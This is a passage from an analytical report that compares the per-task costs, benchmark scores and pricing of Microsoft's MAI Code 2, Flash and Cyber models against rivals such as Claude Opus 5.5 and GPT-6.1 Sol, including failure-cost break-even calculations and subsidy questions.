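The token counts would be the most useful addition. With separate counts for new input, cached input, cache writes and output, a customer could recalculate every bill at current prices, and the estimates above would be unnecessary. Tunguz (2026) noted that Microsoft included average token usage in its June release card for MAI-Code-1-Flash, and predicted that the metric would become a standard.

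Cost by benchmark matters because one expensive benchmark can dominate an average. If Opus 5.5 cost $2 per task on three benchmarks and $19.20 on the fourth, while MAI Code 2 cost $0.309 on all four, the averages would match Microsoft's. MAI Code 2 would then cost about 15% as much as Opus 5.5 on the first three and under 2% as much on the fourth. A customer whose work resembled the first three would save much less than the advertisement suggests. There is no evidence that the costs were this uneven, but the published averages don't rule it out.

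Microsoft also has not said how many times it ran each task or how much the results varied between runs. In its TerminalBench study, GitHub ran each combination at least five times and showed the spread in both cost and pass rate. Chance could hardly explain the twentyfold gap with Opus, but it could affect the comparison between Flash and Luna, which differ by less than three cents per task.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates the cost

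Like Microsoft, OpenAI advertises with its own cost-per-task estimates. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* puts the cost of OpenAI's small Luna model nearly 99% below that of Claude Fable 5 on a test of professional work. Independent testers use similar arithmetic but have no models to sell.

One of the two forms in which Artificial Analysis publishes costs is the total bill for running a model on its Intelligence Index, a fixed set of tests. Tunguz cites bills of $3,357 for GPT-5.5 and $4,685 for Claude Opus 4.8, two models that scored within a point of each other. Both were run on the same tests, so the ratio of their bills reflects both token price and token use, as a cost per task does.

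Artificial Analysis's other measure is the cost per task in its Coding Agent Index, which is closer to Microsoft's test. The index scores a complete agent, meaning a model and a particular harness, so Claude can run in Anthropic's own Claude Code. *GitHub's Copilot Fusion Tops Coding-Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that version 2.1 of the index weights three benchmarks equally: 66 command-line tasks, 132 software-engineering tasks and 124 technical questions. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times.

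In that index, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at its highest setting cost $12.61 per task, twice Microsoft's figure. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show that Microsoft's number is too low, but it does make it less likely that Microsoft exaggerated Opus's cost at maximum effort. A dollar figure also means little outside its own test. If MAI Code 2 had cost $0.309 per task in Microsoft's test, dividing that by Opus's $12.61 in this index would give 2.5%, which would be meaningless because the two costs come from different tasks.

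A useful check would compare MAI Code 2 with its rivals in the same independent test. Artificial Analysis had not listed MAI Code 2 when Aleinikov wrote about the model two days after its launch.

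## Is the coding performance close to that of the dearer models?

On average it is close, if Microsoft's own test is right. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average pass rate, at 65.3%, with GPT-6.1 Sol next at 64.1% and MAI Code 2 just behind at 63.2%. But MAI Code 2 beat Opus on two of the four benchmarks and lost on the other two, once by a wide margin, so how close the models are depends a lot on the kind of work.

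### What the four benchmarks measure

DeepSWE 1.1, from the company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, says Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. A program checks whether the changed software behaves as the task asked and, according to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, accepts any solution that does, whatever its internal structure. The scores therefore don't measure how tidy the code is.

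Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests coding on the command line. Its prompts probably state their requirements in detail, judging by an example from the later Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). That prompt asks for a version of part of a software library that runs at least 5,000 times faster than the original, and it lists the features to leave out.

FrontierCode 1.1, from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the model has to use the code and the project's guidelines to infer what else the maintainer wants. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that graders score each solution against a weighted list of criteria and give it zero if it fails any essential one.

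SWE-Atlas has three parts, which Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* lists as answering questions about complex codebases, writing tests, and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Accounts of Microsoft's test don't specify which parts Microsoft ran.

### What the average hides

Aleinikov gives the scores for MAI Code 2 and Opus 5.5 on each benchmark. For GPT-6.1 Sol, only the average is available.

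| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference in points | MAI Code 2's score as a share of Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 | 106% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 | 107% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 | 75% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 | 93% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 | 97% |

Microsoft rounded the last ratio down to 96%, but no single benchmark gave a ratio near that number. On SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 reached only 75% of Opus's score.

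SWE-Atlas makes up a quarter of the average. Without it, MAI Code 2 would lead Opus by 69.9% to 67.9%. The two models would tie if SWE-Atlas had a weight of about 12%. So if less than about 12% of a customer's work resembles SWE-Atlas, and the rest resembles an even mix of the other three benchmarks, MAI Code 2 should solve at least as many tasks as Opus. If more of the work resembles SWE-Atlas, Opus should solve more.

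Microsoft AI says that MAI Code 2 excels at reasoning across a whole repository, and GitHub recommends it for that and for refactoring. If Microsoft ran the codebase questions or the refactoring tasks in SWE-Atlas, the model did worst at something its sellers recommend it for. Microsoft AI also says the model makes changes that "code maintainers would merge". FrontierCode tests this, and MAI Code 2 did respectably but trailed Opus.

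MAI Code 2 seems to do best when the task is well specified and a program can check the result, and less well when it has to work out how a codebase fits together or what a maintainer would want. Four scores are weak evidence for this pattern, though, and some of the differences are small. The 4.2-point lead on DeepSWE, for example, is about five tasks out of 113. Microsoft probably ran that benchmark at least three times or left out some tasks, because one or two complete runs can't produce a score of 73.2%.

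The FrontierCode figure may also be a score that gives partial credit rather than a pass rate. Cognition publishes both, and its partial-credit score for Opus 5.5 is 54.6%, close to Microsoft's 56.0%. Microsoft therefore probably used that score, in which case its average mixes two kinds of measurement.

Cognition's data also include a rough substitute for one of the missing Sol results. *FrontierCode Main*, a page on the benchmark-collecting site LLM Reference, lists a score of 50.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning effort. That is slightly below MAI Code 2's 52.0%, but Cognition ran Sol in OpenAI's harness, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

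### Did Opus underperform in Microsoft's test?

Microsoft's Terminal-Bench score for Opus 5.5 looks low. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives Opus 87.64% with the Terminus 2 harness, which is the highest score on Vals AI's list and 8.9 points above Microsoft's figure.

Scores on this benchmark often vary with the harness, but usually by less. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.9% in OpenAI's figures and 82.7% in Anthropic's, a difference of 3.8 points. In its July study, GitHub found that Copilot CLI did not noticeably lower the pass rates of older Claude models. The Opus 5.5 result is a reason to doubt that this still holds. Maximum reasoning effort could also have lowered Opus 5.5's score, since longer reasoning makes a model more likely to reach a time limit.

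With a score of 87.6%, Opus would beat MAI Code 2 on Terminal-Bench by three points. Opus's average would rise to 67.5%, and Microsoft's 96% figure would fall to 94%. This substitution is a little unfair to MAI Code 2, which might do better in Terminus 2 too. The Copilot result is still more relevant to customers who use Copilot. Microsoft also does not appear to have understated Opus on every benchmark, since its FrontierCode figure for Opus is higher than Cognition's.

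### Older benchmarks and harder ones

Two of Microsoft's four benchmarks already had harder successors when the MAI models launched. Vals AI now tests new models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead of 2.1. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October, three weeks before Ignite, with larger tasks and stricter grading.

Models that score similarly on the old versions can score very differently on the new ones. This table combines results from Cognition's FrontierCode post and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which presents the company's own coding model. Cognition built SWE-2 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

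| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% |

SWE-2 leads GPT-6 Astra by three points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trails it by more than 30 on version 4. On FrontierCode, its deficit grows from about three points to 19. Cognition has no obvious reason to make its own model look bad, so these results are fairly convincing.

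MAI Code 2 scores about the same as SWE-2 on two of Microsoft's benchmarks, with 73.2% against 73.0% on DeepSWE and 52.0% against 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. It could fall behind on harder tests, as SWE-2 does, while Opus 5.5 still does well on them and has the top score on FrontierCode 2.0, at 45.5%. But models that score similarly on old benchmarks can score differently on new ones, so MAI Code 2 might do better than SWE-2.

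DeepSWE also seems a poor guide to which models can replace an expensive one. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists two lighter models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, at just under 74%. Anthropic's expensive Claude Fable 5.1 scores only 67.4% in Cognition's table, below GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%. But Fable 5.1 ranks first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra in second, in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which tests models on code licensed from private companies. That ranking is also uncertain, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks.

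Microsoft could reasonably reply that it built the model for everyday work, which the hardest tests don't represent. For a routine fix that every model gets right, the cheapest model is the best choice, regardless of how the models rank on FrontierCode 2.0. The older benchmarks may be good enough for comparing models on routine work, but they are weaker evidence that MAI Code 2 can take over the difficult tasks for which customers now pay Opus prices.

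### MAI Code 2 Flash

Flash has a clearer lead over its rivals, and it costs less per task. 吴丽 reports an average of 61.0% on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, against 55.1% for GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Flash's scores on the individual benchmarks are unavailable, so it could still be weak on one of them, as MAI Code 2 is on SWE-Atlas.

Flash averages 61.0% on three benchmarks. On the same three, MAI Code 2 averages 67.0% and Opus 5.5 averages 68.4%. MAI Code 2's 63.2% average also includes FrontierCode, so it isn't directly comparable with Flash's.

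### The front-end comparison

Microsoft also had people judge the model's work on front ends, the parts of programs that users see. According to TrustList, 258 annotators compared results without knowing which model produced them, and preferred MAI Code 2's to a rival's 64% of the time.

Chance is unlikely to explain the result. Even if each annotator made only one comparison, the margin of error would be about six points either way. TrustList does not name the rival, which makes the result harder to interpret. Microsoft also says it tuned the model for dashboards and visualisations, so a test of front-end work probably favoured it. People who judge a finished page also can't easily see whether the code behind it is sound.

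### What Microsoft says the models can't yet do

Microsoft says it has not yet tuned the models for fundamental science research or very long agent tasks, but it doesn't specify how many hours or steps count as "very long". MAI Code 2 does well on DeepSWE tasks, which Datacurve, their creator, calls "long-horizon", so Microsoft presumably means something longer.

None of the four benchmarks seems to test such work directly, so the averages are weak evidence of how the models would do at it. Small error rates also add up over a long task. An agent that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps will complete 40 steps without one about 67% of the time, but 400 steps only about 2% of the time. A model that is slightly less reliable per step can therefore be much less reliable over a long run, including in the always-on use that Microsoft also promotes.

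### Outside tests and developer experience

As of early December 2026, independent testers don't appear to have published results for either MAI coding model. TrustList looked for an outside test and found none, and on 30 November Fadda still described Microsoft's scores as unverified by third parties.

Reports from developers are also scarce. Aleinikov counts more than 330 comments on the launch at Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and says engineers there are waiting for an independent result from Artificial Analysis. He concludes that MAI Code 2 suits high-volume work in Copilot but can't simply replace Opus 5.5 on complex tasks that span a repository. This isn't separate evidence, because he relies on Microsoft's scores.

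GitHub's *MAI Code 2 Degredation* (2026) reports reduced availability in Copilot on 25 November, during the service's first weeks. GitHub blamed an "upstream model provider" and marked the incident as resolved five minutes after its first notice. The incident is not evidence about the quality of the model's code.

### GPT-6.2 Sol

Fadda thinks the same-day release of GPT-6.2 Sol partly weakens Microsoft's claim of near-equal performance. That seems right, but he gives no scores for the new model, and Microsoft's test does not include it.

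Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol averages 67.1%, three points more than GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same cost per task. MAI Code 2 would then have 94% of GPT-6.2 Sol's performance, still for about 40% of the cost. That small improvement would also put GPT-6.2 Sol ahead of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of Opus's cost, which would make Opus a poor standard for judging what is cheap.

### What a failure costs

MAI Code 2 is much cheaper per solved task, at about $0.49, compared with about $1.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $9.66 for Opus 5.5. With the SWE-Atlas pass rates and the same task costs, the figures would be about $0.72 for MAI Code 2 and $10.97 for Opus, so the difference in quality hardly matters on this measure.

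But the measure assumes that a failed attempt costs only its tokens. In practice someone may have to find the mistake and repair it, or it may reach customers. Adding that gives:

expected cost of a task = cost per task + (1 − pass rate) × cost of a failure

Opus becomes the cheaper choice when its extra successes are worth more than its extra token cost. This happens when the cost of a failure is above

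($6.306 − $0.309) ÷ (0.653 − 0.632) ≈ $286

Put another way, Opus solves about one more task in every 48, and the customer pays about $6 extra on each of the 48. The threshold falls as Opus's lead grows:

| Pass rates used | Opus 5.5's lead | Opus is cheaper if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four benchmarks | 2.1 points | about $286 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 4.0 points | about $150 |
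| SWE-Atlas | 14.4 points | about $42 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 or Terminal-Bench 2.1 | none | never |

At $100 an hour, $286 pays for almost three hours of an engineer's time and $42 pays for about 25 minutes. Few routine failures take three hours to fix, but a subtle mistake in a large codebase often takes 25 minutes. Opus could therefore be worth its price for work like SWE-Atlas, even though it costs about 20 times as much per task.

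On the averages, GPT-6.1 Sol becomes cheaper than MAI Code 2 once a failure costs more than about $50, and Opus becomes cheaper than Sol only above about $460. So at $286, where Opus and MAI Code 2 cost the same, Sol is cheaper than both. If GPT-6.2 Sol were three points better than GPT-6.1 Sol at the same cost, it would become cheaper than MAI Code 2 once a failure cost more than about $12.

MAI Code 2 costs about $0.26 more per task than Flash, Microsoft's other model, and scores about six percentage points higher on the three shared benchmarks. By the same formula, it is worth the extra money if a failure costs more than about $4. This figure is rough because MAI Code 2's cost per task also includes FrontierCode.

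These thresholds rest on several assumptions:

- A customer makes one attempt per task, and a failure costs the same whichever model caused it.
- Checking the result takes equally long for every model, so the cost of checking cancels out.
- Each model's average cost per task applies to every benchmark. If Opus used more tokens than average on SWE-Atlas, the $42 threshold is too low.
- The benchmark pass rates carry over to the customer's own work, and MAI models stay at the promotional price.

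Small errors in the pass rates can also change the thresholds substantially. If we use Vals AI's Terminal-Bench score for Opus and leave cost unchanged, the $286 threshold falls to about $139. If Opus had no true lead, no failure cost would justify its price. The $50 threshold is even less certain because the gap between MAI Code 2 and Sol is only 0.9 points, smaller than Opus's lead.

A customer with inexpensive tests that catch every mistake can try MAI Code 2 first and give only the failed tasks to Opus. At the average pass rates, this costs $0.309 + 0.368 × $6.306, or about $2.63 per task, which is about 42% of the cost of using Opus alone. It should also solve at least as many tasks. At the SWE-Atlas pass rates, the cost is about $3.90, or 62% of Opus's. The true saving is probably smaller, because the tasks that MAI Code 2 fails are likely to be harder and more expensive for Opus too.

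## How much of the saving is left at list price, and can Microsoft sustain it?

When the promotion ends in May 2027, MAI Code 2 will still cost about 90% less per task than Claude Opus 5.5, but only 19% less than GPT-6.1 Sol. MAI Code 2 Flash will probably go from cheaper than GPT-6 Luna to about 30% more expensive. In *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Challenges OpenAI on AI Coding Costs*, Jones (2026) tells readers not to expect their own bills to fall by the advertised percentages, partly because the discount is temporary.

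### The comparison at both prices

The discount is 50%, so ending it doubles the Microsoft models' cost per task. This table assumes the discount covers every kind of token and the rivals' prices stay the same.

| Microsoft model and rival | Microsoft / rival, promotional price | Microsoft / rival, list price | Saving, promotional price | Saving, list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.309 / $0.761 | $0.618 / $0.761 | 59% | 19% |
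| MAI Code 2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.309 / $6.306 | $0.618 / $6.306 | 95% | 90% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash and GPT-6 Luna | $0.052 / $0.080 | $0.104 / $0.080 | 35% | none (30% more) |
| MAI Code 2 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.052 / $0.319 | $0.104 / $0.319 | 84% | 67% |

Using the same calculation, Aleinikov puts the larger model's list-price cost at about 10% of Opus's, and the site Fello AI, cited by 송, puts it at about 81% of Sol's.

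The Flash figures are less certain. TrustList found that Microsoft's launch post shows Flash's cost at a 50% promotional price, so the full price should be double. But Flash's list price per token is unconfirmed. Fadda reports that standard prices double after 17 May, but gives token prices only for MAI Code 2. If Fello AI is right that Flash costs a tenth as much per token as MAI Code 2, Flash's list price would be $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, the same as GPT-6 Luna's base prices. Flash would then cost more per task than Luna only because it uses more tokens.

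Flash's higher pass rate makes up for some of the increase. At list price it would cost about $0.17 per solved task, against $0.15 for Luna, a difference of 17%. It would solve about six more tasks per hundred for an extra 2.4 cents per attempt. By the earlier failure-cost formula, Flash would be the better buy whenever a failure costs more than about 41 cents. That pays for 15 seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so the price increase should matter only to customers whose failures cost almost nothing.

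The end of the promotion matters more for MAI Code 2. At list price, Sol becomes the better buy once a failure costs more than about $16, compared with $50 at the promotional price. Both thresholds depend on Sol's lead of only 0.9 points. The threshold for Opus falls only slightly, from $286 to $271.

A customer with steady use would pay the promotional price for about half of the first year after launch. The average cost over that year would be about $0.46 per task, or 61% of Sol's. That is a better figure for an annual budget than either 41%, the share at the promotional price, or 81%, the share at list price.

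The largest savings would remain large at list price, which is double the promotional price. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Code 2 and Flash*, quotes a 5G network operator as saying that its custom version of Flash outperforms GPT-6.1 Sol on standard network analysis and is "50x cheaper". If that figure uses the promotional price, the model would still be 25 times cheaper at list price. However, Microsoft chose the testimonial, and in its own benchmark test the standard Flash model was only about 15 times cheaper than Sol, or about seven times cheaper at list price.

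### How a rival's price cut would change the result

A 19% price cut by OpenAI would erase MAI Code 2's list-price advantage over Sol. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that in September OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cost $4 for input and $20 for output. An OpenAI spokesperson told him that the new prices were permanent.

The next table shows Sol's $0.761 bill after price cuts of different sizes, assuming that Sol uses the same number of tokens and that all its token prices fall by the same percentage.

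| Sol's token prices | Sol's cost per task | MAI Code 2 as a share, promotional price | MAI Code 2 as a share, list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double today's, as before September | $1.522 | 20% | 41% |
| Today's | $0.761 | 41% | 81% |
| 20% lower | $0.609 | 51% | 102% |
| 50% lower | $0.381 | 81% | 162% |

Microsoft's discount roughly offsets OpenAI's September price cut, as the first two rows show. At OpenAI's old prices, MAI Code 2 could have cost about 40% as much as Sol without any promotion. The same is true of the smaller models. OpenAI halved Luna's input price and cut its output price by 58%. Without those cuts, Flash would cost at most 65% as much as Luna at list price.

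The 20% row matches Anthropic's cut in input and output prices from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The same cut to Sol's prices would make MAI Code 2 slightly more expensive than Sol at list price, as would a new version of Sol that used 20% fewer tokens at the same prices.

OpenAI can also lower agents' bills without changing its headline input and output prices. GitHub's price list shows that cached input fell from $0.20 on GPT-6 Sol to $0.10 on GPT-6.1 Sol, while the other prices stayed the same. This reduces the bill for the 40-step agent in the earlier examples by 27%, excluding cache writes. Microsoft's comparison already includes this saving because it uses GPT-6.1 Sol. Another halving would cut the agent's bill by about 18%, making Sol almost as cheap as MAI Code 2 at list price.

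The comparison with Opus is much less sensitive to price cuts. Anthropic would have to cut Opus 5.5's prices by about 90% to match MAI Code 2 at list price. After a 50% cut, MAI Code 2 would still cost about 20% as much as Opus 5.5. A 90% cut to Opus seems unlikely in the near future. Anthropic did cut prices by that much between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, but those are small models.

### Other promotions and other rivals

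Google, like Microsoft, has temporary prices. Its Gemini 4 Carbon promotion was due to end on 1 December. It is also selling a lighter model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of 2026, after which both prices double.

Because of these dates, a price comparison can change several times within a few months. MAI Code 2's token prices are about 67% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's in December 2026. That ratio will fall to 33% when Google's promotion ends in January, then return to 67% when Microsoft's ends in May.

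The savings Microsoft advertises also depend on which rivals it chose for comparison. OpenAI sells a mid-sized model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the same as MAI Code 2's list price. Terra's cached input costs $0.05 per million tokens. If Microsoft charges a tenth of the input price for cached input, as it did in August, MAI Code 2's will cost twice that. Microsoft left Terra out of its comparison, so customers choosing a model for everyday work have no cost per task or pass rate to compare with MAI Code 2's. Terra could be considerably worse at coding.

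Other companies also sell models below MAI Code 2's list price of $1 and $5. In September, Franzen listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a Chinese developer, at $0.66 and $1.98 off-peak and $1.32 and $3.96 at peak. MAI Code 2's token price therefore isn't unusually low, though token prices alone can't show which model is cheaper per task.

### What Microsoft has disclosed about its costs

Microsoft has partly explained why its models are cheap to run, mostly for the earlier, smaller ones. The clearest explanation is in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026). The August model has 138 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 5 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through a few specialised parts of the model. All 138 billion must still fit in memory, but the amount of calculation depends mainly on the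 5 billion active ones.

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it reads, so the August model needs about 10 billion operations per token. Suppose a chip sustains 300 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour to own and run. It could then read 30,000 tokens a second, or 108 million an hour, at a cost of about $0.03 per million tokens. The August model's input price is $0.20 per million, about seven times that estimate.

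The chip figures are only illustrative. The calculation leaves out training, staff and idle chips, and generating text costs more per token than reading it. Even so, the calculation suggests Microsoft could plausibly sell the August model at list price without losing money on each request.

MAI Code 2's size is unconfirmed, but the model is probably larger, since its list price is five times as high for input and about four times as high for output. On the same assumptions, its promotional input price would cover the cost of reading text with up to about 90 billion active parameters, though the limit would be lower with the omitted costs included. A promotional price of $0.50 is therefore not necessarily below cost, but it could be if the model is very large or many of its chips sit idle.

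Microsoft also says its models need fewer tokens. On SWE-Bench Verified, the August model used an average of 8,600 tokens per completed task, against 20,900 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1 it used 17,000, 20% more than Microsoft's June model, though it also solved more tasks. These counts seem too low to include all the context that an agent rereads, so they are a limited guide to the total cost.

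The June model's token savings were smaller in actual use than on a benchmark. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that the model's median token use in Copilot was 10% lower than Haiku 4.5's. On SWE-Bench Verified, its average use was 48% lower. The Copilot figure may be closer to what customers would see, because people give a coding assistant many short requests, which leave less room for savings than a long benchmark task.

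The earlier estimates suggest that lower token use explains part of MAI Code 2's saving against Opus 5.5, but probably none of its saving against Sol.

Older hardware is another source of savings. Microsoft trained the June coding model further for work in Excel, and Microsoft AI says the resulting model can run on Nvidia's older H100 and A100 chips, which "significantly lowers the cost of deployment". It doesn't say by how much, and the larger MAI Code 2 may not run as economically on old chips.

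GitHub credits better models and more efficient serving for the 73% price cut between the June and August coding models. The cut applied to the list price, so it is better evidence of low costs than a temporary discount would be. Microsoft could also have accepted a smaller margin, so its costs may have fallen by less than 73%.

### What outsiders infer

Aleinikov emphasizes Maia 200, the chip Microsoft designed for running models, which he says delivers 1.7 times as many tokens per watt. If so, it uses about 41% less electricity per token than whatever chip it replaces. But electricity is only part of the cost of running a model. If it made up a fifth of the total, the chip would reduce the total by about 8%, far too little to explain a 50% discount.

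Maia 200 could save more if it also costs Microsoft less than an Nvidia chip with the same output. Neither that saving nor the share of MAI Code 2's requests that run on Maia 200 is public. The chip could therefore plausibly lead to future price cuts, but it is weak evidence about the current price.

Microsoft also avoids paying another company for each token. Microsoft AI says it trained the August model end to end on its own infrastructure, and it said in its June launch post that it built the first coding model without distillation (training on another model's outputs). Microsoft very likely has no outside supplier to pay for MAI Code 2 either. Unlike a company that only resells models, though, it has to recover the cost of training.

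Microsoft may also be basing its list prices on OpenAI's. The August model has the same input, cached-input and output prices as GPT-5.6 Luna on GitHub's list. MAI Code 2's list price matches GPT-6.1 Terra's for input and output, and Flash's reported list price would match GPT-6 Luna's. Some of this could be coincidence, since sellers like round numbers. But if Microsoft does follow OpenAI, its list prices are weak evidence of its costs, and it would probably cut prices too if OpenAI made further cuts.

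### Is the low price a subsidy?

Microsoft subsidises a request only if the customer pays less than the request costs to serve, so a discount from list price isn't necessarily a subsidy. Microsoft says its costs are lower but doesn't give a figure, and the margin on MAI Code 2 isn't public. The price alone is therefore not enough to determine whether Microsoft is subsidising requests.

Microsoft has subsidised GitHub Copilot before. When GitHub announced usage-based billing, it said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running models and that the old system was "no longer sustainable". Under that system, a quick question and a several-hour autonomous session could cost the user the same. This shows that Microsoft will bear losses to build up a product, but not indefinitely. The MAI promotion is different because customers pay for each token, so heavy users aren't automatically unprofitable.

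Microsoft's incentive to keep MAI prices low depends on how the customer pays. In the earlier example, a customer pays $19 a month for a Copilot Business seat and uses $16 of Opus 5.5. If that customer switches to MAI Code 2, Microsoft still collects $19 but no longer pays Anthropic for the Opus use. The same logic applies to flat-fee products like Microsoft 365.

Once a customer has used up the monthly allowance, Microsoft may instead earn more from Opus than from MAI Code 2. An average Opus task brings in $6.31, most of which presumably goes to Anthropic. Microsoft's share is not public, but if it keeps 10%, it earns about $0.63 per task. That is slightly more than the $0.62 that MAI Code 2 brings in at list price, before Microsoft pays to run it. Microsoft's profit would then fall when customers switched to MAI Code 2, unless the lower price led them to run more tasks.

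The list price looks sustainable. OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Terra at the same input and output prices, and it attributes its September price cuts to running models more efficiently and caching better. OpenAI could be losing money too, but the similar prices and Microsoft's disclosures about small models make a large subsidy at list price less likely. The promotional price is harder to judge. It may still cover the cost of each request, but it leaves less to pay for training, and Microsoft has committed to it for only six months.

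The planned increase may also never happen. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 and made that price permanent in August, according to Franzen. Microsoft could do the same, or replace MAI Code 2 before the promotion ends. It released a successor to its June coding model after about two months. 송, citing Fello AI, reports that the August model will retire on 18 December, just over four months after its release. Customers planning beyond May should budget for the list price, but they may well be using a different model by then.

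## What do the savings claimed for the security, image, speech and decision models rest on?

The security model's saving depends mainly on the choice of rival, because GPT-6 Astra costs a hundred times as much per token. For images and speech, the savings Microsoft has quantified are for earlier models, and they measure Microsoft's own hardware costs rather than customers' bills. The new image, conversation and decision models have no confirmed cost per task.

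In this table, a question mark means that a figure is unconfirmed. GPUs are the chips that run the models.

| Model | Price | Rival | Quality measure | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | $0.10 input, $0.01 cached input, $0.50 output per million tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Pass rate on CyberGymE2E | More than 98% of the cost per task |
| MAI Image 2.7 | ? | ? | First place in a ranking | ? |
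| MAI Realtime 1, MAI Decision 1.1 and the seventh model | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| MAI-Image-2.5 (earlier) | ? | GPT-Image-2 | No score given | Up to 84% of GPU costs |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro (July) | $5 text input, $8 image input, $106 image output per million tokens | None named | No score given | None |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash (July) | $15 per million characters | None named | No score given | Up to 89% of GPU costs |

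### MAI Cyber 2 Flash against GPT-6 Astra

CyberGymE2E measures how often a model finds real vulnerabilities in software. According to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), Microsoft's model had a pass rate of 92.3%, against 91.5% for its larger rival. The benchmark has 905 tasks, but Microsoft left out 92 that overlapped with its training data and reported on the other 813.

Microsoft was right to leave those tasks out, since its model might have reproduced answers from its training data. But they make up a tenth of the benchmark, which suggests that the training data came from sources similar to the benchmark's. The remaining tasks may therefore resemble the training data more than a customer's private code would.

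The 0.8-point lead is about six tasks out of 813. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about two points, so "matches" would be safer than Microsoft's "beats". One model also had only half the other's reasoning budget. This seems to have been Astra, but TrustList's wording isn't quite clear.

Microsoft worked out the costs from list prices. Astra's prices on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, are $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Each is exactly 100 times the corresponding price for MAI Cyber 2 Flash. If both models used the same number of tokens, Microsoft's would cost 1% as much, whatever the mix of input, cached input and output.

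Microsoft AI advertises "less than 2%" of Astra's cost, which means its model used less than twice as many tokens as Astra, weighted by price. It probably used more, because otherwise Microsoft could have advertised 1%. So the whole saving comes from the token price, and the extra token use reduces it slightly. The higher token use is also consistent with Astra having had the smaller reasoning budget. With an equal budget, Astra would have cost more, but it might also have solved enough extra tasks to take the lead.

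Applying these prices to the 40-step agent from the earlier examples gives its cost in dollars. The figures exclude cache writes and are not the costs in Microsoft's test.

| Model | Cost of the 40-step task | Share of Astra's cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $4.34 | 100% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash, same tokens | $0.043 | 1% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash, twice the tokens | $0.087 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, same tokens | $0.043 | 1% |

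GPT-6 Luna has the same base token prices as MAI Cyber 2 Flash, so a customer who moves a task from Astra to Luna pays 99% less per token without using a Microsoft model. If Microsoft's test is right, its contribution is a cheap model that finds about as many vulnerabilities as an expensive one. That would be an achievement, but showing how much of it comes from Microsoft's security training would require a comparison with Luna.

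Microsoft's other results help only a little with this. On a second security benchmark, WebExploitBench, TrustList reports 40.4% for MAI Cyber 2 Flash and 38.4% for another security model with the same reasoning budget, but gives no costs. One customer found 20% better token efficiency than with several older rival models, which is a tiny difference compared with a hundredfold difference in price.

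The saving claimed against Astra at least doesn't depend on a promotional price. Even if OpenAI halved Astra's prices, Microsoft's model would still cost less than 4% as much.

### What the security model's price suggests about the others

Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes the first security model as a version of MAI-Code-1-Flash with further training in security. The model has 137 billion parameters and uses 5 billion of them per token. If MAI Cyber 2 Flash is about the same size, reading text would cost about $0.03 per million tokens, based on the earlier chip example, so an input price of $0.10 would be plausible without a subsidy.

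Microsoft may have made the new security model from MAI Code 2 Flash in the same way. The two seem to have the same list price, since Fello AI's report implies $0.10 and $0.50 for the coding model. The match makes that reported price somewhat more believable.

The security model's cached input costs a tenth as much as its regular input, the same ratio as for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in August. This supports the earlier assumption that MAI Code 2 also has this ratio.

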